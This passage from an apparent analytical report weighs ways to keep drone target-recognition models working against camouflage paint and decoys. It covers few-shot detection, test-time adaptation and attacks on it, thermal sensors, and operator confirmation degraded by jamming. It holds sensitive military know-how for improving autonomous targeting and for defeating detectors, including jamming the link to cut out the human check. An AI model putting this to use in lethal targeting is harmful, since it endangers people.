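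*On-the-Fly OVD Adaptation with FLAME* (Refael, Aides and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google Research system that combines the two. A large detector first proposes everything that might match a phrase. The program picks about 30 borderline candidates, a person marks each as right or wrong, and a small classifier learns from those answers which proposals to keep. Average precision on one aerial benchmark rose from 31.8 to 54.0 per cent. The paper gives the adaptation time as under a minute in one place and about a minute per label on an ordinary processor in another. Even at the slower rate, 30 labels would take about half an hour, far less time than collecting and labelling thousands of images.

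But the second stage can only filter what the first stage proposes. In another benchmark, the large detector proposed nothing relevant for airports and train stations, so there was nothing to label. If stripes hide a truck from the first stage, adding labels will not recover it. The small classifier can also make detection worse. It raised average precision for large vehicles from 32 to 87 per cent, but lowered it for tennis courts from 77 to 1 per cent.

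These experiments added new kinds of object, not new disguises for a known one, so they are indirect evidence about paint. They suggest that a defender could respond to a new paint pattern with dozens of pictures, if its detector picks up the vehicle at all. The opponent can then paint every truck differently, so that a few pictures no longer represent the group, or put the same stripes on sheds and wrecks to cause false alarms.

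### Models that change while in use

Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, made a case for changing models in Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*. He considered an attacker who tries inputs until the model makes a mistake, then repeats that input. If a model is wrong on a share r of inputs, the attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake. Over m tries, the error rate is about

(m − 1/r) / m

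A model that is wrong 2 per cent of the time will make its first mistake after about 50 tries. If the attacker has 10,000 tries and keeps repeating the input that worked, the model will be wrong on more than 99 per cent of them. A more accurate model only delays the first mistake, and Goodfellow called any fixed model a "sitting duck". Similarly, an adversary who paints trucks to fool a classifier needs to find only one pattern that works and can then use it on the whole fleet.

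Goodfellow's example of a changing defence remembers every input and declines to classify one it has seen before, so an attacker gains nothing by reusing an input that fooled it. He presented this as a toy example, and noted that an attacker could add small variations or, with a copy of the model, find thousands of different mistakes in advance. Declining to answer is also a poor defence for a weapon, because a drone that declines to classify a truck lets it through, whereas a spam filter can treat a doubtful message as spam.

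He hoped for a model that changes so unpredictably that an attacker with a full copy soon loses track of it. A captured drone would then go out of date by itself. But he conceded that nobody could yet verify in advance that a training program would keep producing reliable changes. This is a serious problem for an army that has to retest a weapon's software after every change.

Some defences adjust either the picture or the model during each classification. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine of them by making small changes to the pixels of photographs, tailoring the attacks to each defence. None significantly improved on the best fixed models, and four weakened the model they were meant to protect. One defence had a published accuracy of 79.2 per cent under attack, but Croce and colleagues measured 66.6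 per cent, the same as the model achieved without it. The defences made classification take between 2 and 518 times as long. On a device that normally handles 50 frames a second, the slowest would need about ten seconds per frame.

Later work has not settled the question. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reported that altering each picture before classifying it clearly improved a widely used image-text model, with no training. *ATAC* (2025) then tested that defence and a newer one against attacks designed for each, as Croce and colleagues had recommended. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), however, did not cover attacks that follow a model as it adapts, leaving them for "a separate, substantially harder study."

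All of this concerns deliberate attacks on pixels. Models that adapt in use have a better record with ordinary changes, such as weather or a new camera. Such changes can sharply reduce accuracy. In an experiment in *EmbodiTTA* (2025), recognition of the same objects fell from 94 to 49 per cent when a robot's camera moved outdoors. A common method adjusts the model until its answers on the new, unlabelled images become more confident. This could backfire with a striped truck, because if the model already leans towards "no truck", the adjustment would make it more confident in that mistake.

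The method has also had little testing on object detection, the task a drone performs, in which the model must locate objects as well as classify them. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes such adaptation as established for classifying whole images but "barely explored in detection". Speed is another limit. *Tempora* (2026) evaluates methods under time constraints and argues that a correct answer is useless once a robot has committed to an action. EmbodiTTA reduces computation by adapting only after a large change, but it has to detect that change without labels. *AdaptFly* (2025) lets drones with less computing power fetch stored adjustments from a shared server, which reduces their processing but requires a data link.

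An opponent can exploit the adaptation. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) warn in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* that these models treat the unlabelled inputs they learn from as reliable, so someone who controls part of the input can influence the models' answers. On a road, the opponent controls how most of the relevant vehicles look. This is the least ready of the four approaches for use in a weapon.

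### A second sensor or a human check

Paint that hides a truck from a camera may not change the truck's heat. Suppose the camera model detects 80 per cent of plain trucks and 40 per cent of painted ones, as before, and a thermal model detects 60 per cent of both. If the models' errors are independent and the software flags a truck when either model does, it detects 92 per cent of plain trucks and 76 per cent of painted ones, so the paint lowers the detection rate by 16 percentage points instead of 40.

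The same rule makes decoys more effective. Suppose the camera model takes 70 per cent of mannequins for soldiers and the thermal model takes 10 per cent. Flagging on either signal raises the share of mannequins flagged to 73 per cent, while requiring both reduces it to 7 per cent. But if the software requires both, it finds only 48 per cent of plain trucks and 24 per cent of painted ones. The defender therefore has to decide which error matters more at each stage, for example by searching on either signal but allowing an attack only when both are present.

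The second sensor has to be on the drone already. Ukraine's switch to thermal cameras took two months, which suggests that fitting a sensor can take as long as retraining. The thermal model also needs its own training images. Detectors that work from text may help less here because they learned mainly from colour pictures, as Hofmeijer and colleagues note. The opponent can respond with multi-spectral coverings or by shielding the engine, but this costs more than paint and may be harder to copy in a field workshop.

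A second model can also provide a partly independent check on the same picture. Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) studied this with the US Army Research Laboratory in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*. Their detector looks only for "vehicle" and keeps even boxes with very low confidence, because it often locates an unfamiliar vehicle that it can't identify. A large model that handles both text and images then labels each box. On a road dataset with colour and thermal pictures, the three commercial models they tried gave the right label 55 to 65 per cent of the time, and most of the smaller open models did worse. All of these models were from 2024, and current ones are probably better. The commercial models ran on their makers' servers, so a drone would need a connection to use them.

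Keeping the low-confidence boxes also matters for human confirmation, because an operator can catch trucks the software missed only if it passes on doubtful cases. Ranasinghe and colleagues mention the precaution of flagging anything unlike the training images and asking a human to decide. According to Unmanned Systems Technology, the software company Sightline Intelligence claims that rejecting unfamiliar inputs, instead of forcing a label on them, reduces false classifications and operators' workload, but the workload falls only if nobody has to review the rejected inputs.

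Tsourveloudis considered the best aerial detector unfit for full autonomy but thought operators could filter out its false alarms. The detector produced about 19 boxes per image, 13 of them false, so an operator who spent four seconds on each box would need over a minute per image.

Even with a much better detector, confirmation takes time and data. In a hypothetical case, a drone sends a cropped picture of 50 kilobytes over a link that carries 100 kilobits a second. Sending it takes four seconds, and the operator needs another four to decide and reply. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone travels about 220 metres in that time. If the operator supervises ten drones and each asks for two decisions a minute, each minute's requests need 80 seconds of the operator's time, so requests pile up.

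An enemy can remove the human check by jamming either the picture sent to the operator or the operator's reply. Since jamming usually gets stronger as a drone nears its target, the link tends to fail when the picture is clearest. The operator can confirm the target earlier, from a worse picture, and leave the drone to follow it. Otherwise the drone has to break off or attack based on the software's classification alone. A fibre-optic cable avoids the problem for drones that can carry one.

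Suppose the operator's help raises the share of painted trucks found from 40 to 70 per cent, but the link works on only half the flights. The average share found is then 55 per cent. An opponent who combines paint with jamming gets more from the paint than one who uses paint alone, because jamming cuts off the operator who would have recognised the truck.

### Comparing the four approaches

| Approach | Delay it removes | Computing on the device | New testing |
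|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The whole update, if training covered the countermeasure | No more than before | Full regression test, before the countermeasure appears |
| Phrase or examples | Most labelling and training | Often a much larger detector | The new class and its confusion with others |
| Model that changes in use | Potentially every step | 2 to 518 times as much in the 2022 tests | The method of change as well as the starting model |
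| Second sensor | The wait for an update, if the countermeasure misses that sensor | A second model and its sensor | Both models and the rule that combines them |
| Human confirmation | Much of the same wait, while the link works | Little, unless the software must search for doubtful cases | Operators' speed and errors, with and without the link |

With preparation, testing takes place before the countermeasure is in use, so a slow, thorough test adds nothing to the exposed share. The same is true of a second sensor that is already fitted. Both also work before anyone has noticed a new pattern, whereas a defender has to see a striped truck before describing it to a detector.

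In the earlier example of a 30-day update, labelling and training took six days. If a few examples made both almost instant, the exposed share against an opponent who adapts in ten days would fall only from 75 to 71 per cent. If units could also add the class themselves, without waiting for a new model to be sent out and installed, the update would take 18 days and the share would be 64 per cent. Those 18 days would all be spent on noticing, recovering data, testing and approval.

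If the paint causes a 40-point loss while it works, the slow defender loses 30 points on average. The 18-day update alone reduces that to about 26, and preparation that halves the paint's effect reduces it to 15 on its own. Together they reduce the loss to about 13 points, mostly because of the preparation. If the opponent finds a pattern that the preparation did not cover, the loss rises back to about 26.
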